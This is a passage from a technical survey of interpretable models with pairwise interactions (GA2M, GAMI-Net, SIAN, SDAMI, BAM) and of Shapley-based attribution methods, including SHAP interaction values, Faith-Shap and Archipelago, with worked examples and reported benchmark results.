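Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted a GA2M to data with 46 features on 14,199 patients from one of the original datasets, 11% of whom had died. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, effects the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since such patients may receive earlier and more aggressive care. A doctor can correct a term like this by deleting it or redrawing its curve.

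Other curves revealed problems with the data. The predicted risk hardly changed between heart rates of 40 and 120, a range with no recorded patients. Staff had treated those rates as normal, and the dataset coded them as 0, along with missing measurements. The curve for age was flat up to 50, rose steeply from 66 to 90, and had small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement or a change of insurance might explain the jump at 67, but they couldn't rule out that some of this detail was noise.

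Cross-validation, which compares settings on held-out cases, kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. One combined age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, the pair's contribution to the risk was highest for the youngest and declined with age, while among patients without cancer it rose with age. Adding one curve for age to another for cancer cannot represent this reversal.

| Model | AUC on pneumonia data |
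|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Curves only | 0.854 |
| Curves and 10 pairs | 0.858 |

The curves raised logistic regression's score by 0.011, and the pairs added another 0.003. All the warnings about asthma, lung disease and chest pain came from single-feature terms, and the logistic regression of the 1990s had already shown the asthma effect. So the case is better evidence for readable single-feature terms than for pair terms.

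A PIE model could have shown the same asthma contribution but would have been harder to repair, because deleting the contribution would leave in place whatever the trees had learned about asthma, and nobody could see how much that was. In the GA2M, an editor can check which of the ten pair terms include asthma and correct those too.

Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features. Their model has 4,456 terms, so 500 of them must be pairs. Nobody can inspect every term, so the researchers sorted each patient's terms by how much they added to the risk and discussed the top six. For a patient with a 93% predicted risk, the top four terms all counted earlier hospital stays. Sorting makes individual predictions easier to read, but a dangerous term could go unnoticed if it rarely ranks near the top.

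### Neural versions and higher-order terms

GAMI-Net (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) uses a small neural network for each curve and each pair, so its curves have no sudden steps. It keeps FAST's ranking but restricts which terms can enter and remain. The software trains all the curves, adds them back one at a time in order of variance, and keeps the shortest list whose error on held-out data is within 1% of the best. It then trains at most 20 pairs, prunes them in the same way, and retrains the remaining terms.

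A pair can enter only if at least one of its features still has a curve, a rule known as weak heredity. The rule reduces the number of candidates, but it excludes a pure interaction such as XOR when neither feature has an effect of its own. GAMI-Net also penalises overlap between a curve h_j and a pair term f_jk that shares its feature:

Ω = |(1/n) Σ h_j(x_j) f_jk(x_j, x_k)|

This penalty is weaker than the conditions of functional ANOVA. It discourages a pair term from resembling a feature's fitted curve h_j, but the term can still contain some other functions of that feature. For example, if h_j is a straight line and x_j is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the pair term could contain x_j² − 1 without penalty, because the average of x_j(x_j² − 1) is zero.

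Yang and colleagues tested GAMI-Net on simulated data with 100 features, 94 of them irrelevant. With 10,000 cases, it kept six curves and two pairs, which matches the true function. EBM had no procedure for discarding terms, so it kept all 100 curves and the 20 pairs it was set to include, and the true terms accounted for only about 80% of the total importance. On real data, GAMI-Net discarded a smaller share of terms. It kept 11 of 16 curves and 8 of 20 pairs for a bank's marketing data, and all 20 pairs for hourly bicycle rentals.

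NODE-GA2M, by Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, selects feature pairs while learning their shapes, without a separate ranking step. Its trees use soft cuts, which gradient descent can adjust like the weights of a neural network. Each tree begins with a weighted mixture of features, and training gradually forces the weights onto one or two of them, so any pair can enter the model.

Sparse Interaction Additive Networks (SIAN) extend the idea to groups of three or more features. With 30 features there are 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so testing every group soon becomes impractical. Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, first train an ordinary neural network and measure how strongly groups of features interact in its predictions. They start with single features and work up, considering a larger group only if enough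 of its subgroups exceed a threshold. The final model has one small network for each selected group. Its mean squared error changed with the largest group size as follows:

| Dataset | Curves only | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to five features | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
| California Housing | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
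| Wine quality | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 |
| Song year | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 |
| Household energy | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 |

For bicycle rentals, the pair of hour and working day accounts for most of the improvement. Demand peaks at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days but stays steady through the afternoon on other days. The heat map for this pair and the curve for temperature together explain 84% of the variance. A black-box term could capture the same pattern, but its output wouldn't show that hour and working day were responsible.

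Triples of features helped as well. When Enouen and Liu added them to NODE-GA2M, its error fell by 21% on California Housing, from 0.222 to 0.175, and by 5% on wine. One of the California Housing triples combines latitude, longitude and the population of a census block.

On the household energy data, every version with interactions had a higher error than the version with curves alone. But on a dataset with the same name and number of rows, PIE explained 55% of the variation and a GAM only 17%. The two teams may have split the data differently, which can change whether interactions appear to help or hurt because the measurements were taken one after another in a single house.

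An ordinary network beat SIAN on the song data and on a physics dataset, and Enouen and Liu infer that both datasets contain important interactions among more than five features. The inference is weak, because NODE-GA2M beat the five-feature SIAN on both datasets with no interactions larger than pairs. Part of SIAN's shortfall must come from how well its small networks fit each term.

### Asking a foundation model which terms to include

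A tabular foundation model is a large network trained on many tables that can make predictions for a new one without further training. One example is TabPFN, which was trained entirely on synthetic tables. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) use such a model to choose interactions. Their method, TabDistill, gives TabPFN the dataset and uses SPEX to explain its prediction for each case. SPEX hides different combinations of features, records how the prediction changes, and fits a short formula to those changes to find the most important interactions. TabDistill then counts how often each interaction appears across all cases and passes the most frequent ones to an EBM, which makes the final predictions without TabPFN.

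Jia and colleagues compared TabDistill with FAST and with RuleFit, which takes interactions from the rules in a tree ensemble. They used 35 regression and 44 classification datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and 10 features, and allowed one to eight interactions. The table gives average ranks among nine methods, where lower is better.

| Interactions allowed | Regression error: TabDistill | Regression error: FAST | Classification AUC: TabDistill | Classification AUC: FAST |
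|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 3.56 | 2.80 | 4.05 |
| 5 | 3.27 | 5.00 | 4.11 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 3.27 | 4.68 | 4.00 | 3.66 |
| 8 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 3.59 | 3.77 |

TabDistill had its clearest advantage when the model could include only one interaction, and FAST ranked slightly better on AUC with five or six. The comparison is not quite even, because TabDistill could choose groups of three features while FAST could choose only pairs. One triple term can represent three pairs, so some of TabDistill's lead may come from larger terms rather than better choices. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. On prices of 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars, with ten interactions per method, the average error was 536 with TabDistill and 540 with FAST, less than 1% apart. Five of TabDistill's ten terms there each involved three or four features, too many to show in a single heat map.

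The datasets also had too few features to test the hardest case, where there are too many pairs for an EBM to include them all. Nine features give only 36 pairs, which an EBM could include in full. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX takes a lot of computation on large datasets and that any false interactions in the foundation model may carry over into the EBM.

### One network for a few selected features

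The Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions (SDAMI) lies between PIE and a GA2M. Hung, Lin and Calhoun (2025), in *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions*, keep a single unreadable network for interactions but restrict which features it receives. The model has the form

f(x) = Σ f_j(x_j) + κ(x_I)

where I is a short list of features. If 4 of 150 features are on the list, the other 146 cannot affect κ at all. Changing one of them changes the prediction by exactly the change in its curve, a guarantee that PIE gives only for features its trees happen not to use. For the four on the list, a reader knows that they may interact but not how.

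Hung and colleagues choose the feature pairs by looking for an "effect footprint", the average output of the interaction at each value of a single feature. They fit a sparse additive model to all features and discard those whose curves are flat. They then use a group lasso to select which of the remaining features need a curve and which pairs interact. With these selected, they train a small network for each curve and one shared network for all the interacting features. They also offer a variant that keeps the selected pairs separate, as in a GA2M.

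This method finds an interaction only if its features also predict the outcome individually. With XOR, neither feature does so when the two are independent and each is 1 half the time. Hung and colleagues prove that these individual effects vanish only under special symmetry, which they consider rare in practice. But an effect can be too small to detect without being zero. If each XOR feature is instead 1 in 45% of cases, each alone accounts for just 1% of the variance.

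Hung and colleagues present SDAMI as free of heredity rules, but whether it is depends on what counts as a main effect. Under functional ANOVA with independent features, a feature's footprint is its main effect. SDAMI's screen therefore requires both features in a pair to have a main effect, which is stricter than GAMI-Net's rule.

The same issue affects their simulations, which used 150 features and as few as 150 cases. The setting they call "only interaction effects" adds two copies of e^(sin x + cos z − 1), with different features in each copy. Each copy is a product of two positive functions, and for the distribution they used, a functional ANOVA calculation assigns only about 15% of its variance to interaction. SDAMI had the lowest error, 0.46, but a version of NODE-GAM with no interactions reached 0.52 and a linear lasso reached 0.61. SDAMI recovered 60% of the true terms in this setting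 and included almost no false ones.

The results on real data suggest that the design is most useful when there are few cases. On brain responses to 300 images, with 1,800 features per image, SDAMI's error was 0.62, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary neural network and 0.74 for NODE-GA2M. On the much larger California Housing data, NODE-GA2M had a lower error than SDAMI, 0.50 compared with 0.53.

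### Making each pair simple enough to audit

Even a short list of heat maps may not be readable. Koike argues that practitioners cannot check the surfaces in EBM and NODE-GA2M against what is known about the subject, because the contours are so irregular and the local changes so sharp. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) raises a related concern about EBMs, that expert knowledge may not justify a transparent model's explanations.

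Koike's Bivariate Additive Models (BAM) limit every term to one smooth hill or valley over two features. Eight numbers describe it: a height, two coordinates for the centre, an angle, and four widths, one for each direction along the two axes of the ellipse. As in NODE-GA2M, each term starts with a mixture of all features, and training gradually narrows each of its two inputs to a single feature. BAM has no separate curves, but a term becomes a curve if both inputs narrow to the same feature. The result depends on the random starting point, so Koike trains each model ten times and keeps the one with the lowest training error.

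A model of survival on the Titanic uses only three terms and a constant. The first term raises the log-odds of survival for women in first class, the second lowers them for adults in third class, and the third raises them for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, the terms are 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097, and the constant is −0.010. They add up to about −1.92, nearly all of it from the age and class term, which gives the passenger a 13% chance of survival.

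With 15 terms, BAM predicted hourly bicycle rentals with a typical error of 66. EBM's error was 100 with curves only and 49 with pairs. EBM's default settings allow up to 78 plots for the 13 features in these data, so BAM achieved about two-thirds of the improvement EBM got from adding pairs, with about a fifth of that maximum number of plots. On California Housing, BAM's error of 0.59 was higher than EBM's with curves only (0.55) or with pairs (0.46). House prices there have several peaks along the coast, and each probably needs its own hill.

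Another drawback of BAM's simplicity is that its terms do not separate single-feature effects from interactions. The hill for women in first class contains part of the effect of being a woman, part of the effect of travelling first class, and their interaction. To find the total effect of sex, a reader has to combine two of the three plots. Hills can also overlap and partly cancel each other, and Koike leaves whether the terms are identifiable to future work.

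### Named pairs or one black-box term

To see what each design can represent, suppose three drugs do harm only when a patient takes all three, and that half of all patients take each drug, independently of the others. Functional ANOVA divides this harm into three single-drug effects, three pair interactions and one three-way interaction, all with the same variance.

| Model | Share readable from curves | Share readable from heat maps | Share in a black box | Share the model cannot represent |
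|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves only | 43% | 0% | 0% | 57% |
| GA2M with all three pairs | 43% | 43% | 0% | 14% |
| PIE | 43% | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| SDAMI with one shared network | 43% | 0% | 57% | 0% |

The figures assume that each model fits as well as it can and that single-drug effects stay in the curves. PIE can predict the harm perfectly but does not identify the drugs that interact. SDAMI identifies them but does not show their combined effect. A GA2M shows each pair's interaction, but its predictions are wrong because it has no term for all three drugs.

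Pair terms also make it harder to work out the effect of changing one feature. In an EBM with 20 features and 100 pairs, the average feature appears in ten heat maps as well as its own curve, so a reader must consult eleven plots to see how changing it would affect the prediction. Those plots are enough to find the answer, whereas with PIE the reader has to run the trees again. But PIE's list for a single prediction has at most 20 contributions and one leftover, while the EBM's has 120 entries.

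A model can combine the two designs by fitting curves and pairs first and then fitting a black box only to what remains. In the drug example, this would reduce the unreadable share from 57% to 14%. Enouen and Liu object that such a model still offers no insight into higher-order interactions and that a neural network used this way is as prone to overfitting as any other. The unreadable part may often be small, though. In Bénard's decompositions of boosted-tree models on nine datasets, curves and pairs together missed at most 3% of the variance. This figure does not measure how many of the pairs a person would have to read.

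## Crediting one prediction to features and pairs

GA2Ms and PIE show interactions separately from single-feature effects. SHAP lists only single features, so it divides every interaction among them. The methods can therefore give quite different lists of contributions for the same prediction.

If a model computes the AND of two independent features that are each 1 half the time, its mean prediction is 0.25. When both features are 1, the prediction is 1, which leaves a difference of 0.75 to explain. Functional ANOVA gives 0.25 to each feature and 0.25 to the pair. SHAP gives 0.375 to each feature and has no entry for the pair.

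### The Shapley value

SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are features and the payoff is a prediction. For any group of features S, let v(S) be the average prediction over all cases with the features in S fixed at their values in the case being explained. For AND at (1, 1), v is 0.25 with no features fixed, 0.5 with either one fixed, and 1 with both fixed.

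Now fix the features one at a time. If x₁ comes first, the average rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so x₁ earns 0.25 and x₂ earns the remaining 0.5. In the opposite order, x₁ earns 0.5 and x₂ earns 0.25. The Shapley value is a feature's average gain over all possible orders, here 0.375. For M features in a set N, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all groups S that exclude feature i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

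Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show why a single order isn't good enough. Their first model predicts a disease risk of 80 for people with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, with a mean of 20. An older method credits features in the order the tree splits on them. This tree splits on fever first, so a patient with both symptoms gets 20 for fever and 40 for cough. A second model adds 10 points of risk for anyone with a cough, and its tree splits on cough first. The older method now gives cough only 25, although the model depends on it more. Shapley values give cough 30 in the first model and 35 in the second. They are the only contributions of this kind that always add up to the prediction, give nothing to missing features, and never fall when a feature's impact rises.

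Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people to divide the 60-point rise in the first model between fever and cough. The most common answer was an even split. But people could assign credit only to the two symptoms, so their answers don't show whether they would have preferred to credit the combination separately.

### Equal shares of every interaction

Functional ANOVA shows what the averaging does to interactions. With independent features, v(S) is the sum of all the terms whose features all belong to S. When a new feature joins the group, it brings in its single-feature effect and every interaction whose other members have already joined. An interaction among k features therefore goes entirely to the member that joins last. In a random order, each member is last with probability 1/k, so on average they all get equal shares:

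φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

Game theorists already knew this formula. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) use it in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* to work out what a reader can learn from Shapley values. The table shows the formula applied to AND and XOR.

| Function and case | Prediction minus mean | Effects of x₁ and x₂ | Pair | Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
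| AND at (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375, 0.375 |
| AND at (1, 0) | −0.25 | 0.25, −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.125, −0.375 |
| XOR at (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| XOR at (1, 1) | −0.5 | 0, 0 | −0.5 | −0.25, −0.25 |

The feature x₁ equals 1 in both XOR cases, but its Shapley value is +0.25 in one and −0.25 in the other. Each value is half of the interaction between the two features. A PIE model that perfectly separated feature contributions from the interaction would assign zero to each feature and ±0.5 to the black-box term, so a reader would see that neither feature predicts anything alone. The Shapley values for a single case wouldn't distinguish XOR from an additive function in which each feature contributes 0.25.

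Shapley values have an advantage over a single leftover number because they credit the features that took part in the interaction. But they mix that credit with those features' own effects.

The mixing can also hide a feature's influence. Suppose the prediction is x₁ + x₁x₂, with independent features that average zero, and a case has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2. The single-feature effect of x₁ is 1 and its half of the interaction is −1, so the Shapley value of x₁ is zero, even though raising x₁ to 2 would move the prediction from −1 to −2.

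Because of these shares, a plot of a feature's Shapley values against the feature's value usually shows a cloud of points instead of a curve. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) connects this to disagreements between models. In a tree trained on an interaction between two features, the SHAP value of one feature contains a term that depends on the other, whereas in a linear model it depends only on how far the feature is from its mean.

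Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, place Shapley values between two simpler measures. A feature's pure effect is v({i}) − v(∅), which leaves out all interactions. Its full effect is f(x) − v(N without i), which includes the whole of every interaction the feature takes part in. For AND at (1, 1), each feature has a pure effect of 0.25, a Shapley value of 0.375 and a full effect of 0.5. The pure effects add up to 0.5 and the full effects to 1, so only the Shapley values add up to f(x) − v(∅), which is 0.75.

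Pure and full effects each need just two values of v, so comparing them to test for interactions takes little computation. Fumagalli and colleagues explained how a language model rated the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect and a positive full effect, because it reverses the meaning of "bad".

### What happens to the other features

All these numbers depend on how v(S) treats the features outside S. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three choices:

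- The baseline version gives them fixed reference values.
- The interventional version, used so far, draws them from the whole dataset, whatever the values in S.
- The observational version draws them only from cases that match the values in S.

With a baseline of (0, 0), AND at (1, 1) has no single-feature effects and a pair effect of 1. Each feature's Shapley value is therefore 0.5 instead of 0.375.

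The interventional and observational versions agree when features are independent, but otherwise they can credit different features. Suppose a function returns x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. If both equal 1, the interventional version gives x₁ the full credit of 1. The observational version gives x₁ 0.75 and x₂ 0.25, because it has the same flaw as Hoeffding's formula.

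Fumagalli and colleagues simulated the problem with four features, one of which had no influence on the outcome. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9, the observational version gave the irrelevant feature as large a pure effect as the others. The interventional version avoids this, but it evaluates the model on combinations of values that may never occur, where its predictions can be unreliable.

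### When a list of single features misleads

In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2019) trained a random forest to predict survival on the Titanic from age, sex and ticket class. The forest predicted a 96% chance of survival for a two-year-old boy in second class. They then fixed his features one at a time in different orders.

| Order | Sex | Age | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
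| Sex, then class, then age | −0.19 | +0.81 | −0.07 |
| Sex, then age, then class | −0.19 | +0.27 | +0.48 |
| SHAP | −0.09 | +0.41 | +0.24 |

Second class lowers the boy's chances by 7 percentage points in the first order and raises them by 48 in the second. Most people in second class were adults with poor chances, but a child there was much more likely to survive than one in third class. The 55-point gap between the two class figures is the interaction between age and class once sex is fixed. It is about as large as the difference between the boy's prediction and the average. SHAP averages over the orders, so its +0.24 for class does not show that the sign depends on which other features are already fixed.

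Gosiewska and Biecek also compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to predictions for cases similar to the one being explained. LIME's signs were the opposite of SHAP's for all three features, but the LIME figures may describe the chance of death rather than survival. LIME assigns +0.41 to being male, which would be a strange finding about survival on the Titanic, and reversing all three signs would make them match SHAP's. This possibility weakens the evidence that the two methods disagree.

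In a broader test, Gosiewska and Biecek applied their method, iBreakDown, to 50 cases from each of 28 datasets, with four models per dataset, for a total of 5,600 explanations. The method lists a pair of features as one entry if their interaction is larger than the separate effect of either feature. They write that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their results add up to about 36%.

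| Model | Explanations with at least one interaction |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees with one question each (additive) | 15% |
| Boosted trees of depth 2 | 33% |
| Boosted trees of depth 3 | 46% |
| Random forest | 51% |

As expected, models that can represent more interactions produce more of these entries. The 15% for additive models shows that the method can report interactions even for models built without them. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute this to correlations in the data. The scale may be another cause, because boosted trees for yes-or-no outcomes normally add up in log-odds, whereas the Titanic explanations are in probabilities. The counts also don't measure how much the interactions matter, since an interaction can be tiny and still exceed two separate effects that are close to zero. Still, for random forests, about half of the lists of single features left out an interaction larger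 than either feature's separate effect.

### SHAP interaction values

Lundberg and colleagues extended SHAP from a list to a matrix. For features i and j, they start from

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The Shapley interaction between features i and j is based on the gain from adding both to a group S, minus the gains from adding each one alone. The method averages this difference over all groups S that contain neither feature, then puts half in cell (i, j) and half in cell (j, i). The diagonal cell for feature i holds the rest of its Shapley value. For AND at (1, 1), the diagonal cells are 0.25 each and the off-diagonal cells are 0.125 each, which matches functional ANOVA once you add the two halves.

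Each row sums to one feature's Shapley value, and the whole matrix sums to the prediction minus the mean. Interactions among three or more features have no cells of their own, so they are spread over the pairs and the diagonal.

Applying the Shapley formula directly requires computing v for all 2^M groups of features. For trees, Lundberg and colleagues found a shortcut that tracks all the groups in one pass down each tree. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. It took 0.08 seconds to compute the Shapley values for a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features. Computing the interaction matrix multiplies the running time by roughly the number of features.

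The same algorithm could divide the output of PIE's boosted trees among specific pairs of features, and the diagonal would show any single-feature effects the trees had absorbed. Wang and colleagues did not try this, and the results would need careful interpretation when features are correlated, as in Bénard's comparison on California Housing.

### n-Shapley values and the recovery result

Bordt and von Luxburg generalise the matrix to groups of any size. Their n-Shapley values have an entry for every group of up to n features. With n = 1 they are ordinary Shapley values, and with n = 2 they are SHAP interaction values. When n equals the number of features, they form a complete decomposition, which is functional ANOVA if the features are independent and v is computed by averaging over the data.

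Going from n − 1 to n adds entries for groups of n features and adjusts the entries for smaller groups so that all the entries still add up to the prediction. The step from 1 to 2, for example, subtracts half of each pair's interaction value from the entry of each feature in the pair. Later steps use other fixed coefficients, known as the Bernoulli numbers.

The main result concerns models whose interactions involve at most n features. For such a model, n-Shapley values return the model's own terms:

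Φ_S(x) = f_S(x_S) for every group S of up to n features

A purely additive model has no interactions to share out, so ordinary Shapley values recover its curves. A GA2M has none larger than pairs, so SHAP interaction values recover its curves and pair terms. Both results require either an interventional v, which allows any dependence among the features, or an observational v with independent features. Without independence, an observational v can credit a feature the function doesn't use, as it did when it moved a quarter of the credit to x₂ for the function that returns x₁.

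The recovered terms can differ from the curves and tables stored in the software because they are centred according to v. If a GA2M's pair tables still contain single-feature effects, the explanation moves those effects to the curves. The terms also match only when the explanation uses the scale on which the model is additive, so a model that is additive in log-odds needs an explanation in log-odds.

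Bordt and von Luxburg checked the result on an additive model of travel data from the US census. They used Kernel SHAP, a standard program that approximates Shapley values. Its values for one feature lay almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature, even where the curve jumped. The result also gives a reason to discourage interactions during training. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) proposes a penalty that pushes a neural network towards the additive case, where SHAP values and shape functions coincide.

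For a model with interactions of every size, only the complete decomposition is exact, and it quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Bordt and von Luxburg evaluate v for every group of features, or 1,024 groups for 10 features and over a million for 20. Each value is an average that they have to estimate from data. They tested this on checkerboard functions, which consist of a single interaction among k features. With enough samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction but not measure it accurately with a reasonable number of samples. With too few samples, the estimates included interactions among fewer than k features, which these functions do not contain.

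### Faith-Shap

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, treat the explanation as a regression problem. They look for one number E_T for each group T of up to ℓ features, so that for every group S, the numbers of all the groups inside S add up to roughly v(S). They minimise

Σ μ(S) · [ v(S) − Σ E_T ]²

where the inner sum covers every T inside S with at most ℓ members. The weight μ(S) is infinite for the empty group and for the full group, so the explanation matches the mean and the prediction exactly. For other groups it is proportional to 1 / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)], where d is the number of features and C(d, |S|) counts the groups of that size.

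With ℓ = 1, the solution is the ordinary Shapley value. For larger ℓ, Tsai and colleagues prove that this is the only fit of its kind that keeps four properties of Shapley values: it adds up to the prediction, treats interchangeable features alike, gives no credit to features without influence, and explains a sum of two functions by adding their explanations. "Faithful" here means close to v for every group of features, which is different from listing the terms that a model actually added.

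An example with a team of 11 people illustrates Faith-Shap. The team earns 1 for each member and loses 0.2 for each pair of members, because they might not cooperate, but a person working alone earns nothing. The full team earns 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0, so every Shapley value is zero. Faith-Shap with pairs gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.19, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the payment rule. The Shapley Taylor index, an earlier method, measures a person's individual effect only when nobody else is present, so it gives zero to every person and every pair.

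The second-order n-Shapley values, calculated from the same figures, are 0.5 per person and −0.1 per pair. They also add up to zero, but they describe smaller teams less accurately. The methods disagree only because of the exception for people working alone. Without it, no interaction would involve more than two people, so by the recovery result all three methods would return exactly 1 per person and −0.2 per pair.

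An exact calculation again needs v for all 2^d groups. Sampling groups and solving the regression takes much less computation. On bank marketing data with 17 features, Tsai and colleagues needed 894 model evaluations to reach a given accuracy with Faith-Shap, compared with 7,368 for Shapley Taylor and 10,422 for the Shapley interaction index. Part of this difference comes from the estimation method, since they used regression for Faith-Shap and random orderings for the other two.

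### Archipelago

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, avoid overlapping entries altogether. Their method, Archipelago, looks for features that interact and merges them into separate "islands". For each pair, it measures the interaction twice, with all other features at their actual values and then with all of them at a baseline. It selects the strongest pairs and merges any that share a feature. The contribution of an island I is

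φ(I) = f(actual values in I, baseline elsewhere) − f(baseline)

Archipelago measures the joint effect of a group of features, including the separate effects of its members. In a film review, "bad" and "awful" each lower the predicted rating, but together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects. The joint effect is therefore negative, while the pure interaction, which excludes the separate effects, is positive. Tsang and colleagues argue that readers would find a positive score for two negative words confusing.

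If the islands contain all the interactions, their contributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. The search needs model evaluations proportional to the square of the number of features, plus one for each island. With 40 features, there are 780 pairs to test, compared with about a trillion possible groups.

The savings depend on assuming that interactions among more than three features never require a mixture of actual and baseline values. Tsang and colleagues tested detection on four artificial functions with 40 features. Archipelago ranked the true pairs perfectly on all four. Most of the alternatives did so on the first, but did little better than chance on the other three. Those three functions were built around the kinds of interaction Archipelago detects, so the comparison favours it.

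Merging can also put too many features in one island. If size interacts with location and location interacts with age, all three form one island, even if size and age don't interact with each other. In a model with many overlapping pairs, one island could contain nearly every feature. Its contribution would then be nearly the whole prediction, which explains no more than PIE's leftover would.

### One interaction under each rule

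The differences are easiest to see when an interaction involves more features than the explanation can represent. Suppose four drugs cause harm of 1 when a patient takes all of them and no harm otherwise. If we compare a patient who takes all four with one who takes none, the function has a single term, a four-way interaction of 1.

| Method | Each drug | Each pair | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|
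| Shapley values | 0.25 | no entry | no entry |
| n-Shapley values, n = 2 | −0.25 | 0.33 | no entry |
| Faith-Shap with pairs | −0.20 | 0.30 | no entry |
| Shapley Taylor with pairs | 0 | 0.17 | no entry |
| n-Shapley values, n = 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Archipelago | no entry | no entry | 1 |

Every row adds up to 1 across the four drugs and six pairs. But a doctor reading the second or third row could conclude that each drug protects patients when taken alone, although it has no effect on its own. The single-drug entries are negative because they offset the six pair entries, which add up to more than 1. Adding pairs to an explanation can therefore make its single-feature entries worse if the model contains interactions among three or more features.

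### How hard additive models are to explain

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) show in *Additive Models Explained* that whether Shapley values are easy to compute for a purely additive model depends on the curves, the inputs and the task, even though each value is just the height of a curve minus its average. They assume independent features and ask whether a fast exact algorithm exists for every model of a given type.

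| Model and inputs | Numerical outcome | Yes-or-no label |
|---|---|---|
| Any additive model, each feature with a short list of possible values | fast | hard |
| Splines, other inputs | fast | hard |
| Neural networks or boosted trees as curves, other inputs | hard | hard |

"Hard" means #P-complete, a class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. Splines are easy because a formula gives their average. A neural network's curve can be so irregular that finding its exact average is hard, even with only one input. Labels are hard because the model applies a threshold to its sum to get a yes or no, and the threshold creates interactions among all the features.

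These are worst cases, and common practice avoids many of them. EBM bins numerical features, which puts it in the first row. Explaining the log-odds instead of the final label removes the threshold. Bassan and colleagues also show that when features have few possible values, rounding the model's coefficients makes even the label problem manageable.

They leave models with interactions to future work. The same reasoning should still give a fast algorithm for a GA2M with binned features and a numerical outcome when the features are independent, because computing each Shapley value requires only the averages of the curves and of the rows and columns of the pair tables.

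## Measuring the interaction term and penalising it during training

A modeller needs to measure the size of the interactions to judge how much a list of single-feature contributions leaves out. Researchers have proposed several measures, which can give very different values for the same model.

### What lowers the π-score

PIE's π-score, the R² of the additive part divided by the R² of the whole model, can fall below 1 even when the model contains no interaction. Suppose the outcome has a variance of 1, the whole model predicts it perfectly, and the black-box term adds 0.5 to every prediction. The additive part is then 0.5 too low for every case, so its mean squared error is 0.25, and its R² and the π-score are both 0.75. A constant of 1 would lower the score to 0.

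PIE's additive part has its own constant, so the trees should rarely contain a large one. But single-feature effects in the trees also lower the score. This is why the score fell from 0.72 to 0 in the second house model, even though the predictions and their interaction share of 7% stayed the same.

A harmful interaction can also raise the score. Suppose the outcome is x₁ plus noise, each with variance 1, and an overfitted black box adds a spurious interaction with variance 0.5. On new data, the additive part explains half of the variation and the whole model explains only a quarter, so the π-score is 2, even though the interaction accounts for a third of the variance of the predictions.

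The π-score equals 1 minus the interaction share if the additive part is the best additive fit and the model's remaining errors are pure noise. Wang and colleagues' training procedure for PIE doesn't guarantee either condition. The measures below use only the whole model's predictions, so they don't change if the black box contains a constant or absorbs a single feature's effect.

### Measures that use only the predictions

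The interaction share compares a model f with its best additive approximation a:

interaction share = E[(f(x) − a(x))²] / Var f(x)

*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) defines the pure interaction between two features, or two groups of features, as this same residual f − a, even when the features depend on each other. Estimating it requires fitting one additive model.

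They also show that comparing how much of the outcome's variance each feature explains alone with how much the features explain together is not a reliable way to measure interaction. Take two normally distributed features with variance 1. If they are independent and the outcome is x₁ + x₂, each explains half of the variance and together they explain all of it. The same is true if their correlation is 0.5 and the outcome is x₁ + x₂ + √6·x₁x₂, because the overlap between the features cancels the gain from the interaction. Yet the interaction share is 0 in the first case and 26% in the second.

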